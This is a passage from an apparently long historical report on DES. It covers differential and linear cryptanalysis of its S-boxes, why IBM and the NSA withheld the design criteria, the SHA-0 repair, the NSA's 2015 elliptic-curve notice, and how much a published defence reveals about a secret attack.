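| Remove the permutation P | P-2, P-3 | 2^19 |

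In the third row of the table, the eight S-boxes keep their contents and change only their positions. Placing S1, S7 and S4 side by side in that order raises the chance that a difference vanishes in all three from 1/234 to 1/73, which reduces the work of the attack by a factor of about 500.

Completely random S-boxes are extremely weak, but random S-boxes that satisfy S-3 come surprisingly close to DES in resistance. S-3 prevents a difference in the private bits of one S-box from vanishing, so the attacker needs at least two active S-boxes, which lowers the probability. Biham and Shamir estimate that attacks in the stated range exist for more than 90 percent of such ciphers. A designer who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis could therefore have produced a reasonably resistant cipher just by making each row contain every number once. That cipher would probably be weaker than the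 comparison suggests, because Biham and Shamir report only the attacks they found, and an S-box that breaks S-4, S-5 and S-6 may allow other patterns that they did not look for. For DES itself, Matsui's search has ruled out better patterns.

After Biham and Shamir published their first results, several researchers proposed S-boxes in which every nonzero input difference produces all 16 output differences equally often. An attacker could only guess which output difference would occur, but one of the 16 is zero. A difference confined to the input bits that only one S-box receives would therefore produce no output difference one time in 16, and the attacker could repeat this every two rounds. Biham and Shamir calculated that even 29 rounds of such a cipher would be weaker than the 16 rounds of DES. The DES designers had accepted quite uneven tables, in which some predictions are correct a quarter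 of the time, in exchange for zeros where the attacker most needed a nonzero entry.

Other apparent improvements also failed. Ordinary addition is more complicated than XOR, but using it to mix in the key inside f lowers the number of chosen plaintexts the attack needs to 2^39. No other choice of P can strengthen DES against the repeating pattern, because the pattern does not depend on P. About 9 percent of random choices of P allow much faster attacks, because they send two output bits of some S-box back to its own private bits.

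These experiments show how finely the designers had adjusted DES to this one attack. They had not adjusted it to every attack.

### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric presented a different attack, described in *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (1994). Linear cryptanalysis works with single messages, rather than the difference between two messages that differential cryptanalysis follows, and looks for places where an S-box behaves almost like a simple XOR.

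The worst case is S5. Schneier, in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis*, explains that its second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, compared with 32 if the two were unrelated. A low match rate is as useful to an attacker as a high one, because the attacker can predict that the two differ and be correct for the other 52 inputs, or 81 percent.

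The input bit is a message bit XORed with a key bit. Suppose an attacker could see the message bit and the four output bits for many encryptions. The key bit is 0 if the message bit is usually the opposite of the XOR of the outputs, and 1 if the two usually agree. The attacker needs enough messages to distinguish either pattern from chance, but does not need to choose them.

The attacker cannot see inside the cipher, so they join relations from successive rounds so that the hidden bits cancel. This leaves a relation between some of the plaintext, ciphertext and key bits. Cryptographers measure its strength by its correlation, which is twice the probability that the relation holds, minus one. The correlation is 1 if the relation always holds, −1 if it always fails, and 0 if the bits are unrelated. For the relation at S5 it is −5/8. The correlations of the joined relations multiply, so the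 result becomes weaker with every active S-box, much as the probability of a characteristic falls. The number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation of about 2^-20 requires somewhat more than 2^40 texts.

To attack the full cipher, the attacker uses a relation that covers rounds 2 to 15 and guesses the six key bits that enter one S-box in round 1 and the six that enter one S-box in round 16. The relation shows up clearly in the plaintexts and ciphertexts only when the guess is right. The right guess gives 12 key bits, and the relation itself gives one more. Exchanging the roles of plaintext and ciphertext gives another 13, and the attacker finds the remaining 30 by trying every combination.

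In *The First Experimental Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Matsui (1994) reports carrying this out on twelve computers in the summer of 1993. The attack used 2^43 known plaintexts, about nine trillion, and found all 56 key bits in fifty days. It was the first successful experimental break of the full sixteen rounds. Matsui spent forty of the fifty days generating the plaintexts and ciphertexts himself, because no real user would supply them.

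The new attack needs about a sixteenth as much text as the differential one, and the attacker does not have to choose any of it. Coppersmith still considered it no real threat to DES. The victim's machine would need more than two years to encrypt the text at a million bytes a second, and trying every key was much easier.

### What S-2 left out

Rule S-2 addresses this kind of weakness, but only for one output bit at a time, so it does not cover the relation at S5, which uses all four together. Coppersmith gives a stronger rule, S-2′, under which no XOR of any selection of output bits may be close to an XOR of input bits. He writes that this rule would have been more useful but that, to the best of his recollection, it was not among the criteria.

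He adds that S-2 was "almost achieved" and helped DES to resist the new attack. However, the S-boxes satisfy it only loosely. De Meyer and Vaudenay tested them against a limit of 26/64 on the correlation between any one output bit and any XOR of input bits, and only three of the eight passed. With combinations of output bits allowed, the best S-box had a maximum correlation of 28/64, compared with 40/64 for S5. Every S-box of this size has some nonzero correlation. Coppersmith recommends larger S-boxes and more rounds for future ciphers, but larger S-boxes were not feasible on the chip of 1974.

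Schneier mentions the possibility that the designers knew of linear cryptanalysis but decided that something else mattered more. Coppersmith had encouraged this speculation by refusing to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team knew. The order of the S-boxes is good evidence that the designers didn't know of linear cryptanalysis. Matsui compared the 40,320 possible orders and found that about 85 percent resisted it better than the one in DES, many of them without weakening the cipher against the differential attack. He judged that the designers had been unlucky. A team that knew of both attacks could have gained the extra protection by reordering its existing tables, without adding hardware.

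## Why the design criteria were withheld and who decided it

Coppersmith writes that IBM kept its design rules private until 1994 because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, "a powerful technique that can be used against many ciphers". This, he writes, would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

A country can lose such a lead if its rivals use a new attack or protect themselves against it. The NSA's internal writings suggest it worried more about rivals protecting themselves. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for newcomers to the agency, Boak (1981) describes a consensus there that unrestrained academic research could do harm. In this view, American researchers would probably help countries whose messages the NSA was reading to build better ciphers. Boak thought it less likely, though possible,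 that they would publish a method that endangered American ciphers.

Thomas Johnson records the same fear in *American Cryptology During the Cold War, 1945-1989 Book III* (1998), a partly declassified internal history of the NSA. When senior staff discussed in 1977 what to do about public cryptography, G Group, on the code-breaking side, wanted to do nothing. It argued that any public discussion would draw attention to weak ciphers and could lead other nations, especially in the Third World, to buy more secure equipment.

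Neither Boak nor Johnson mentions differential cryptanalysis in these passages, and both describe attitudes from a few years after the decision about DES. The passages make Coppersmith's second reason credible but don't document it. They also suggest that the NSA might have objected to publishing the criteria even if no reader could have worked out the attack from them, since a foreign cipher designer could have followed the criteria without knowing their purpose.

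### Who asked and who agreed

Coppersmith does not say who made the decision. He writes that "after discussions with NSA, it was decided" that disclosure would reveal the attack, and later that "there was concern" about national security.

According to Branstad and colleagues' record of the September 1976 workshop, a participant asked how IBM had chosen the S-boxes. Tuchman answered that when IBM tried to get the algorithm approved for export, it discovered that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". The NSA had asked the company not to divulge them. The next day Hellman asked whether all of IBM's attacks on the cipher were classified too. Tuchman said they were, and that the NSA had asked IBM not to release details of any attack it had tried.

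NBS confirmed the arrangement in its written answers to the workshop's questions, saying that the government would not publish design criteria that overlapped with classified ones and that the designers had agreed not to publish them either. In *Crypto*, a popular history of the period, Levy (2001) also writes that IBM kept its work secret at the agency's request.

The NSA asked IBM to withhold the design criteria, IBM agreed, and NBS accepted the result. The workshop record describes a request and an agreement, with no mention of a formal order. But IBM was not entirely free to refuse, because it needed the government's permission to export equipment containing the cipher, and the request arose from that process. According to Johnson, the NSA had also given Tuchman a security clearance, which would normally oblige him to protect any secrets the agency shared with him.

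The government's legal power over work a company had done by itself was much less clear. Boak admits that the NSA had little leverage over private research. Its staff had made "half-hearted attempts" to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons, on which the Atomic Energy Act restricts even private work, but the public saw no comparable danger. He also says that companies rarely wanted to publish their code-breaking research in detail. IBM may therefore have seen little reason to resist, at least before suspicions of a trapdoor began.

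Several people at the workshop thought IBM should be free to publish principles it had discovered independently, even if the government considered them classified. Herbert Bright, who ran a computer security company, called the restriction "very surprising and disappointing". Ruth Davis, who headed the computer institute at NBS, replied only that her agency would forward questions outside its responsibility to the agencies involved.

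### Who found the attack first

Coppersmith writes that his team knew of differential cryptanalysis "as early as 1974", but does not explain how they learned of it. The workshop report gives the designer's explanation that IBM had derived its criteria independently and that they matched some classified criteria. If so, the NSA already had similar criteria when it saw IBM's design, and presumably knew the attack that made them necessary.

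The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives a different version of IBM's explanation, in which the sensitive information emerged while the NSA was testing IBM's algorithms and the agency then asked IBM not to discuss it publicly. This could mean that the NSA taught IBM something about attacks, or that IBM had found the attack itself and learned from the NSA only that it was secret.

IBM's name for the method, the "T attack", is weak evidence that IBM discovered it independently. A team that had learned of the attack from the NSA would have had less need to name it, though it might still have invented a neutral name for a secret it had been given.

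Tuchman's statements in 1976 are better evidence. He did have a motive to play down the NSA's influence, since critics were accusing the agency of tampering with the cipher. But his explanation also gave those critics a good argument for publication, which he would have avoided if he had been inventing a convenient account. He gave it within about two years of the events, long before outsiders knew of an attack that anyone could take credit for. IBM probably did find differential cryptanalysis on its own, after the NSA. How long after is unknown, since neither the Senate committee nor Johnson dates the agency's discovery.

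### Who shaped the S-boxes

The accounts of the S-boxes conflict more sharply. Tuchman insisted that IBM had developed the algorithm entirely by itself and that "the NSA did not dictate a single wire!" At the workshop he said that the published algorithm was exactly the one IBM had submitted. But Schneier (1996) reports in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that Alan Konheim, another of the developers, said IBM sent the S-boxes to Washington and got back different ones, which then passed IBM's tests.

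The two government accounts fall between these. The Senate committee concluded that the NSA "indirectly assisted in the development of the S box structures" but did not tamper with the design, and that IBM made all the pertinent decisions. Johnson describes a closer partnership. After the first call for candidates failed, the NSA began to design its own cipher. Then Howard Rosenblum, its deputy director for research and engineering, learned that Tuchman was adapting Lucifer, an earlier IBM cipher. The NSA brought Tuchman in to work jointly on the adaptation and, in Johnson's account, worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes.

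Johnson also explains why an agency that reads foreign messages would do this. Some staff objected because a good public cipher could spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the telephone calls of the American government and defence companies. Those who thought protecting American communications was more important won the argument.

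The NSA then tried to limit the damage, hoping that a single dominant standard would drive out competing ciphers. It also wanted this standard to resist every attack except a massive search through the keys. That would explain why it helped strengthen the S-boxes while pressing for a shorter key. IBM started at 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56.

Both government accounts have weaknesses. The Senate staff began their study in late 1977, when the people involved still remembered the events well, and they interviewed representatives of the NSA, NBS and IBM. But the study is classified, and the public summary is only four pages long. The summary dates the September 1976 workshop a year too late and wrongly describes the S-boxes as the part of the algorithm that "governs the iterative process". Given these errors, the exact meaning of "indirectly" in the summary does not deserve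 much weight.

Johnson was writing more than twenty years after the events. His notes for this passage of the NSA history cite later internal papers, including a 1996 article, rather than documents from the time. He also writes that NBS called a meeting in August 1976 to calm a dispute that he dates to July 1977. By 1998 cryptographers knew that the S-boxes were strong, so the NSA stood to gain from claiming some of the credit.

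Richard George, who had served on one of the teams that evaluated DES, spent a year reconstructing the NSA's role from notes and documents of the period. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), he was surprised by how many people had been on teams he didn't know about, and he found that the teams' notes did not all match. Tuchman and Konheim may likewise have seen different parts of the work.

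A description of how IBM produced the tables removes some of the conflict. Hughes (2004), in *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, passes on what Tuchman had told him:

1. The team wrote a set of mathematical requirements.
2. A large IBM computer, a 360/195, ran over a weekend and printed out S-boxes that met them.
3. The chip developers worked out which of the candidates would need the smallest chip, and the team chose one of those.

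Hughes was told that the NSA had no part in the final selection once the requirements were set.

This is a second-hand recollection from about thirty years later, but it agrees with what people said at the time. Tuchman told the 1976 workshop that IBM had taken a large set of strong S-boxes and selected the ones that needed the smallest circuits. In written comments in June 1977, the NSA also said the S-boxes were chosen randomly and then tested against design criteria.

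Hughes's account rules out NSA involvement after the requirements were set, but not before. If the agency had suggested a new or stricter requirement earlier, IBM would have had to run the program again and would have got different tables. The NSA could therefore have strengthened the S-boxes without choosing any of their entries, which fits both government accounts and Coppersmith's remark that the agency gave IBM "technical advice". But Konheim remembered the new tables coming back from Washington, so he would have to be wrong about where they came from for this explanation to hold.

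The NSA's comments of 1977 also suggest that it had not designed the rest of the cipher. When the company Lexar criticised the table that selects the key bits for each round, the NSA replied that the choice was "probably" based on chip layout or engineering convenience. The agency would hardly have needed to guess if it had chosen the table itself.

IBM therefore most likely wrote the requirements, with some advice from the NSA, and generated the tables. None of the accounts identifies a rule that came from the agency. If there was one, IBM was protecting the NSA's knowledge as well as something IBM had discovered itself.

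### How the secrecy worked

The reasons for the design and the attacks IBM had tried were secret, but anyone could read, build and test the algorithm itself. NBS argued that a standard did not have to include all its design criteria if it was useful, gave competing manufacturers an equal chance to use it, and was explicit enough for them to build it. That answered the complaint that IBM had an unfair advantage in making chips. But the workshop report concedes that outsiders could have checked the cipher's strength more easily with the criteria.

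IBM's staff had to defend the cipher in public without revealing its design criteria. When David Kahn, a historian of cryptography, asked why IBM had not chosen the S-boxes at random, Tuchman replied, "The method used produces a stronger algorithm." This was true, but he could not say which attack the algorithm was stronger against.

Konheim challenged the mathematicians at the workshop to invent a workable attack on DES, even with almost unlimited plaintext and ciphertext. Tuchman said that IBM had tried many things until its staff were "collectively frustrated", and wished that the others would work on the problem until they felt the same. Both men belonged to the team that, according to Coppersmith, knew differential cryptanalysis well. They could keep it secret without lying, since Tuchman's report that 17 person-years of analysis had found no shortcut was true. But the people he was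 encouraging to look for a shortcut did not know that the team was withholding its best method.

The NSA disclosed some of the criteria. Lexar had found regularities in the S-boxes, and the NSA's comments of June 1977 address each one. The agency wrote "S-box design criterion" beside several of them. One was that changing a single input bit always changes at least two output bits, which is Coppersmith's rule S-4. NBS printed the comments in its workshop report that September, 17 years before Coppersmith's paper. An attentive reader could therefore have known that the rule was deliberate, but the comments do not explain its purpose.

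### The disclosures of 1992 and 1994

Coppersmith first told outsiders what the team knew after the attack had become public. In a note at the front of their book, Biham and Shamir write that he contacted them shortly before the manuscript went to the publisher and revealed that the IBM team had known of the attack all along. They add that the team "had to keep this information secret for 18 years" for reasons of national security, and decided to speak after Biham and Shamir had rediscovered and published the attack.

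"Had to" is their paraphrase, and it suggests more compulsion than Coppersmith's own wording. They also say the team decided to speak, and they do not mention the NSA. Neither account makes clear whether IBM asked the agency for permission. By then the first reason for secrecy no longer applied, because the attack that the criteria would have revealed was already in print.

Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known, saying only that he still believed the cipher to be viable. Boak had explained the reason for such refusals in 1981, when discussing whether the NSA could break DES. He wrote that a "no" would set an upper limit on the agency's abilities and a "yes" a lower limit, and that both were important secrets. Similarly, a "yes" from Coppersmith would have revealed how much IBM knew, and a "no" would have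 told cryptographers that a stronger attack existed.

The *IBM Journal of Research and Development* received Coppersmith's paper in March 1993, more than a year before publishing it. He wrote it partly to end speculation about a trapdoor, and explained that IBM had been hiding the algorithm's strengths rather than any weakness.

| Year | Event | Years after 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | The IBM team knows of the attack | 0 |
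| 1988 | Biham and Shamir begin to investigate it | 14 |
| 1989 | Shamir demonstrates an attack on eight-round DES without explaining the method | 15 |
| 1990 | Biham and Shamir publish the attack | 16 |
| 1992 | Coppersmith tells them that IBM already knew | 18 |
| 1994 | Coppersmith publishes the criteria | 20 |

Counting from 1974, IBM and the NSA had the attack to themselves for at most 16 years. The true figure is lower because Biham and Shamir were using the method before they published it. Coppersmith also notes that Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on the Japanese cipher FEAL contained some of the same ideas. Another government may have discovered the attack earlier and kept it secret too. If the criteria were already classified when IBM arrived at them, the NSA must have known of the attack before IBM did.

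## What a published defence tells an attacker

The DES design that NBS published in March 1975 contained the complete defence against differential cryptanalysis, but outsiders took another fifteen years to publish the attack. How much they could have worked out sooner depends on what IBM and the NSA had released and what they had withheld.

### Five things to release or withhold

Someone who knows of an attack and has built a defence against it can release or withhold each of five things. This division is original to this report.

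| What the owner can release | In the case of DES | What a rival could have learned from it in 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| The hardened product | The S-boxes and the permutation P | How to build one strong cipher, and that its tables are not random |
| The rules it satisfies | Coppersmith's criteria | How to build other ciphers of this type, and that the designers cared how outputs change when inputs change |
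| The reasons for the rules | Each rule makes a predicted pattern of differences less probable | The attack itself |
| The fact that an attack exists | A shortcut works against many ciphers of this type | That it is worth searching for one, and that existing ciphers may be unsafe |
| The strength of the attack | About 2^47 chosen plaintexts against DES, and 2^21 if the S-boxes are random | Which ciphers to replace first, and that the attacker must choose the text |

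The strengths in the last row are Biham and Shamir's later figures, since Coppersmith does not report what IBM estimated in 1974.

Officially, outsiders received only the finished cipher, but Tuchman came close to disclosing that an attack existed at the 1976 workshop. Branstad and colleagues record him saying that the cipher needed non-random S-boxes to be secure and that IBM's criteria matched classified ones. A foreign cryptographer could have concluded that some attack defeats ciphers with random S-boxes and that the NSA already protected its own ciphers against it. Several critics who heard these remarks worried about a trapdoor instead.

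The owner of an attack can also reveal that it exists, and roughly how strong it is, without releasing any defence. Shamir did this in 1989 when he demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES but kept the method to himself. According to Coppersmith, Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on FEAL, shortly before Biham and Shamir's papers appeared. The demonstration may have encouraged Murphy, but he could equally have started from den Boer's earlier attack on FEAL.

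### Reading the rules off the DES tables

Outsiders began analysing the S-boxes as soon as they had them. Coppersmith credits a Stanford report of September 1976, by Hellman, Diffie and five colleagues, with recovering several of the design criteria by reverse engineering. The group found structure it could not explain but did not discover differential cryptanalysis.

Recovering a rule of this kind takes more patience than insight. S-5, for example, requires at least two output bits to change when two inputs differ in exactly the two middle bits. S1 turns 000000 into 1110 and 001100 into 1011, so two output bits change. The eight S-boxes contain 256 such pairs of inputs, and all of them follow the rule. Each row of an S-box contains every number once, so the two outputs always differ, and 4 of the 15 possible differences change only one bit. If the pairs were independent, the chance that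 none of the 256 had a one-bit difference would be (11/15)^256, or less than one in 10^34. An analyst who noticed this pattern could therefore be sure that someone had intended it.

Other regularities were just as striking but had no known purpose. In S4, you can calculate each entry in the second row from the one above it by swapping the first two bits, swapping the last two, and then flipping the middle two. The first entry in the first row, 7, is 0111 in binary. The swaps give 1011, and flipping the middle bits gives 1101, or 13, which is the entry below it. The same steps turn the third row into the fourth. John Scantlin of Lexar, which found this relation, told the workshop that his company knew "how the algorithm works, but not why it works". Schneier reports that Lexar concluded that some of the structures strengthened DES and that others appeared to weaken it.

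The NSA's comments of June 1977 helped to show which structure in the S-boxes was deliberate. The agency wrote that some of it probably came from the design criteria, and that some might have come from the chip layout or from quirks of a computer program. It called the relation in S4 interesting but harmless. It confirmed that the rule about single-bit changes was a design criterion, and so was S-5, which requires the input difference 001100 to change at least two output bits. It also attributed a pattern of four zeros in one of Lexar's tables to a criterion whose description fits S-6. S-3 was plain from the published S-box tables. By September 1977, a reader of the workshop report could have assembled four of the six S-box rules that protect DES against differential cryptanalysis.

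Lexar had listed input differences and recorded how the outputs changed, which is close to the difference table the attack relies on. It lacked the idea of following a pair of messages through several rounds. The rules did not reveal this idea, because each also has an ordinary explanation. Any designer wants a small change in the message to spread quickly through a cipher, and S-3 to S-6 all look like ways to achieve that.

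S-7 and S-8, which are not among the criteria the NSA confirmed, are harder to explain without differential cryptanalysis. A designer has little reason to set the limit in S-7 unless someone might try to predict the output difference. S-8 would have revealed even more, because it singles out three neighbouring S-boxes. A reader who wondered why would have been close to finding the repeating pattern that Biham and Shamir used. Publishing the complete list in 1977 would probably have revealed the attack, as IBM and the NSA feared, although publishing half of it apparently did not.

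The evidence for that last point is limited. Few cryptographic researchers worked outside the NSA at the time, and a foreign agency that had deduced the attack from the tables would not have published it.

### The one-bit change to SHA

The Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) is an example of a product that outsiders could compare before and after its repair. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string, called its fingerprint. People who sign documents electronically usually sign the fingerprint, so nobody should be able to find a collision, which is two messages with the same fingerprint. SHA's fingerprints have 160 bits, so a birthday attack, which hashes messages until two fingerprints match, should need about 2^80 messages.

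The NSA designed SHA, and NIST issued it in 1993. Two years later an addendum to the standard altered one step. *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* recounts that the stated purpose was to correct a technical weakness, but nobody explained what the weakness was. The NSA had reportedly found a collision attack faster than the birthday attack. Cryptographers now call the original version SHA-0 and the repaired one SHA-1.

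The function takes in 512 bits of message at a time, as sixteen words of 32 bits, and expands them into eighty words. It then mixes one word into its internal state at each of eighty steps. In SHA-0, each new word is the XOR of four earlier ones:

W(i) = W(i−3) ⊕ W(i−8) ⊕ W(i−14) ⊕ W(i−16)

SHA-1 calculates the same XOR and then rotates the result one bit to the left, so the leftmost bit moves to the right end. This is the only difference between the two versions.

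In their 1998 paper, Chabaud and Joux showed what the rotation prevents. Their attack resembles differential cryptanalysis:

1. The attacker changes one bit of one word, which disturbs the internal state.
2. They change selected bits in the next five words to cancel the disturbance as it moves through the state. If every correction works, the state after six steps is the same as for the original message.
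3. They combine several such disturbances into a pattern that the expansion can actually produce, since an attacker can choose only the first sixteen words and the formula determines the other 64.

The third step is easy in SHA-0. XOR acts on each bit position separately, so the second bit of each of the eighty words depends only on the second bits of the first sixteen. The expansion therefore splits into 32 identical small expansions, each turning 16 bits into 80. Chabaud and Joux could check all 65,536 possible inputs to a small expansion, and found 128 that met their basic conditions. Corrections sometimes fail because other parts of SHA are not linear, but with the best pattern Chabaud and Joux expected a collision after about 2^61 attempts, roughly 500,000 times less work than the birthday attack.

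The rotation mixes bits from different positions, so the expansion can no longer be split by bit position. SHA-0 has patterns with as few as 27 disturbances, but Chabaud and Joux concluded that SHA-1 almost certainly has none with fewer than 100. Each disturbance makes success at least four times less likely, so a hundred of them would reduce the probability to about 2^-200. The attacker can arrange the first few with little computation, but the attack is still far slower than the birthday attack.

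An analyst in 1995 could have seen where to look from the addendum alone. It changed one operation in the expansion, and the obvious effect was to mix bit positions that had been separate, so the secret attack probably exploited that separation. Chabaud and Joux do not say whether they reasoned this way, but they observe that the new expansion "seems to be designed to counter this kind of attack". Another researcher had independently found a similar attack in 1997.

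Outsiders needed two or three years to reconstruct the attack on SHA-0, compared with fifteen for DES. This was partly because differential cryptanalysis was public by 1995 and far more people worked on cryptography than in 1976. But comparing the versions before and after the repair must also have helped. Outsiders couldn't do this with DES, because IBM never published a weaker version of the S-boxes alongside the strong one.

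The reconstructed attack on SHA-0 also helped researchers attack the repaired function, SHA-1. In 2005 they published a collision attack on SHA-1 that built on the SHA-0 work and needed about 2^69 operations.

### The NSA's notice of August 2015

The NSA released a repaired version of SHA, but in August 2015 it released only advice, and experts could not agree on the agency's reasons.

The advice concerned public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. RSA, the older method, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while the newer elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem and can use much shorter keys. The NSA had promoted elliptic curves for years, but in the notice it told suppliers who had not yet adopted them to avoid spending much on the change and to prepare for post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed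 to resist quantum computers. It cited progress in quantum computing. The security news site Threatpost, which dates the statement to 19 August, reported that cryptographers did not believe this explanation.

The NSA also revised its list of approved methods, dropping P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, but keeping the larger P-384. It also accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys, although this is only about as strong as P-256 against the known attacks. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) examines theories about the agency's motives.

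| Explanation | In its favour | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA can break elliptic curves | P-256 vanished from the list | Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show no such lead, and outsiders had found no general attack in 30 years |
| It expects a quantum computer soon | The notice cites quantum research | Its quantum work was only part of a $79.7 million programme, a tiny share of its budget |
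| It can break RSA and wants people to keep using it | Factoring methods have improved greatly | No direct evidence |
| It can break post-quantum methods and wants a hasty standard | Many of the proposals are complicated, and some earlier versions had failed | Russia and China would probably find the same weaknesses |
| It wanted to spare government agencies the cost of upgrading twice | An NSA official said so | The notice addressed everyone, including companies |
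| It wanted Russia and China to waste money on quantum computers | The United States used a similar strategy in the Cold War | No direct evidence |
| It wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves | The leaks had exposed its back door in a random-number generator based on them | The notice would then have served the agency's reputation rather than its users |

Koblitz and Menezes reject an eighth theory, that the NSA worded its notice carelessly, because the agency drafts such statements sentence by sentence and its later revision changed nothing important. They do not settle on any of the other theories, but they report signs that politics mattered more than mathematics, since the notice surprised both NIST and researchers on the NSA's own defensive side.

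The removal of P-256 is the most specific clue. The best general attack on an elliptic curve with n points takes about n^(1/2) steps, or 2^128 for P-256. If the NSA had found an attack that takes only n^(1/3) steps, breaking P-256 would take about 2^85 steps, and P-384 would provide the 2^128 security that P-256 was supposed to. Koblitz and Menezes take this possibility seriously partly because the agency had already changed the SHA standard without explanation, probably because it had found an attack. They also note that Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange published an n^(1/3) method in 2013. That method was useless in practice because it first required n^(2/3) steps of preparation, or about 2^171 for P-256, but the NSA might have found a version that needed less. The removal could also have an innocent explanation, since ordinary attacks might be able to break P-256 within a few decades.

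An agency that drops one key size and keeps the next may disclose roughly how strong its attack is, even if it says nothing about the method. This clue has become more interesting since the NSA's December 2026 advisory on elliptic curves. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) interprets the advisory as announcing a weakness the agency had long known.

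### How much a warning reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a notice should change an observer's mind. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agency has a secret attack on a widely used method. The agency then suddenly advises everyone to stop using the method. The observer thinks an agency with an attack would be six times as likely to give this advice as one without, say 60 percent compared with 10 percent.

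Suppose that ten of 100 agencies in this position hold an attack, and six of those ten issue the advice. Of the 90 that hold no attack, nine issue it anyway, for budgetary or political reasons. Fifteen agencies therefore issue the advice, and six of them hold an attack, so the probability that an agency issuing the advice holds an attack is 6/15, or 40 percent.

The observer multiplies the original odds of 1 to 9 by six and gets 6 to 9. The advice has therefore raised the probability that an attack exists from 10% to 40%, but it is still more likely that there is none. The observer also hasn't learned anything about how an attack would work.

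The result depends mostly on how easily the agency could have had another reason to act. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to add a single rotation to a two-year-old standard without explanation. If an observer considered that change fifty times as likely from an agency with an attack as from one without, the probability that the agency had an attack would rise from 10 percent to 85 percent. An agency that reviewed its recommendations every year and often retired methods as a precaution would reveal much less by retiring one because of an attack. If the advice were only one and a half times as likely from an agency with an attack, the probability would rise from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

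An agency's past behaviour also affects how much outsiders can infer from an unexplained change. After outsiders found the flaw in SHA-0, they had reason to treat the next such change as stronger evidence of a secret attack, as Koblitz and Menezes did.

### Two questions about any defence

Whether a defensive measure is a separable finding, like the safe maker's second bolt, depends on two questions:

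1. Can defenders use the measure without knowing the reason for it?
2. Can an attacker rebuild the attack from the measure?

The measure is separable if defenders can use it and attackers cannot rebuild the attack.

A bank could buy a DES chip and benefit from the S-boxes without knowing why they contained those numbers, but people who wanted to design or modify a cipher could not benefit in the same way. At the 1976 workshop, Neil Sloane of Bell Labs called the regular structure unacceptable and recommended random S-boxes. His colleague Robert Morris replied that well-designed S-boxes must be significantly better than random ones. Morris was right, but neither of them had the information to prove it. Some participants proposed to XOR IBM's S-boxes with others chosen by NBS and by the engineers' association IEEE, to rule out a planted trapdoor. That would have removed the suspicion but very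 probably also most of the protection, because the combined tables would in general no longer satisfy IBM's rules.

More than a decade later, designers still had too little information. *Dependence of output on input in DES*, a study from the 1980s, searched for regularities in the cipher partly because knowing its strengths would make it easier to define new standards. In early 1990, Adams and Tavares noted that some of the S-box criteria "have never been published".

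How much a published defence tells an attacker depends largely on how closely it fits the attack. A defence that counters only one attack usually adds little overhead, because it changes nothing else, but it shows where the weakness is. A more general defence adds more overhead and reveals less. Hellman suggested one at the workshop when David Snow of the Mitre Corporation proposed attacking DES from both ends towards the middle. Hellman said that even if the attack worked, the designers would only have to double the number of rounds.

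Doubling the number of rounds would also have made differential cryptanalysis much harder. In a cipher like DES but with typical random S-boxes, a difference repeats every two rounds with a probability of at least 1/8. With 32 rounds, the attacker needs about fourteen repetitions, whose combined probability is at least (1/8)^14, or 2^-42, so the attack takes up to about 2^42 pairs of messages. The same cipher with sixteen rounds would take about a million pairs, and DES itself takes 2^47. Advising other designers to use 32 rounds would have given them much of the protection of IBM's S-boxes and revealed almost nothing, since extra rounds help against nearly every attack, but it would have halved the speed of their ciphers.

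The repair of SHA is a harder case. Manufacturers could protect their users from the attack on SHA-0 by adding one rotation, without knowing why it was needed. But analysts could see from the rotation which part of the original to examine, and attackers could probably rebuild the attack from it.

Every option open to the NSA had a drawback. Leaving the standard alone would have kept the attack hidden, but left users with a function the agency reportedly knew was weak. It could have asked NIST to replace the whole function, or hidden the rotation among several unnecessary changes. Either would have made the weakness harder to locate, but manufacturers would have had more to rebuild and test, and unnecessary changes can introduce new weaknesses.

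Whether to publish such a defence depends largely on timing. If defenders can adopt it in a year and attackers need three years to work out what it was for, publishing it protects most users, even though the attack eventually becomes public. Publishing is harder to justify when the same attack also works against other systems, whose owners have no fix and do not know they need one. Differential cryptanalysis was such an attack, so publishing the DES criteria was riskier than the strength of DES itself would suggest.

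## What the secrecy gained and what it cost

DES users gained a great deal from IBM's knowledge of the attack because IBM used it to design the S-boxes, not because IBM kept the design rules secret. The attack would require a victim's machine to spend 38 years encrypting the attacker's messages. With random S-boxes, this would have taken about 17 seconds. Because the protection was built into the chip, publishing the design rules in 1977 would not have weakened it, just as Biham and Shamir's later publication of the attack did not.

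The secrecy itself could help only by keeping the attack from others, who might have used it against weaker ciphers or defended their own ciphers against it.

### What the NSA may have gained

No public record shows how many foreign messages, if any, the NSA read with differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith writes that the United States had a competitive advantage to protect, but gives no example of its use. Allied agencies stayed guarded long after the attack was public. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Farquhar (2008) recalls asking an officer of Australia's signals intelligence agency in the late 1990s what the allies called the method. The officer thought about it and declined to answer. This is one man's recollection, but if the agencies would not disclose even a name, they were unlikely to disclose what they had read.

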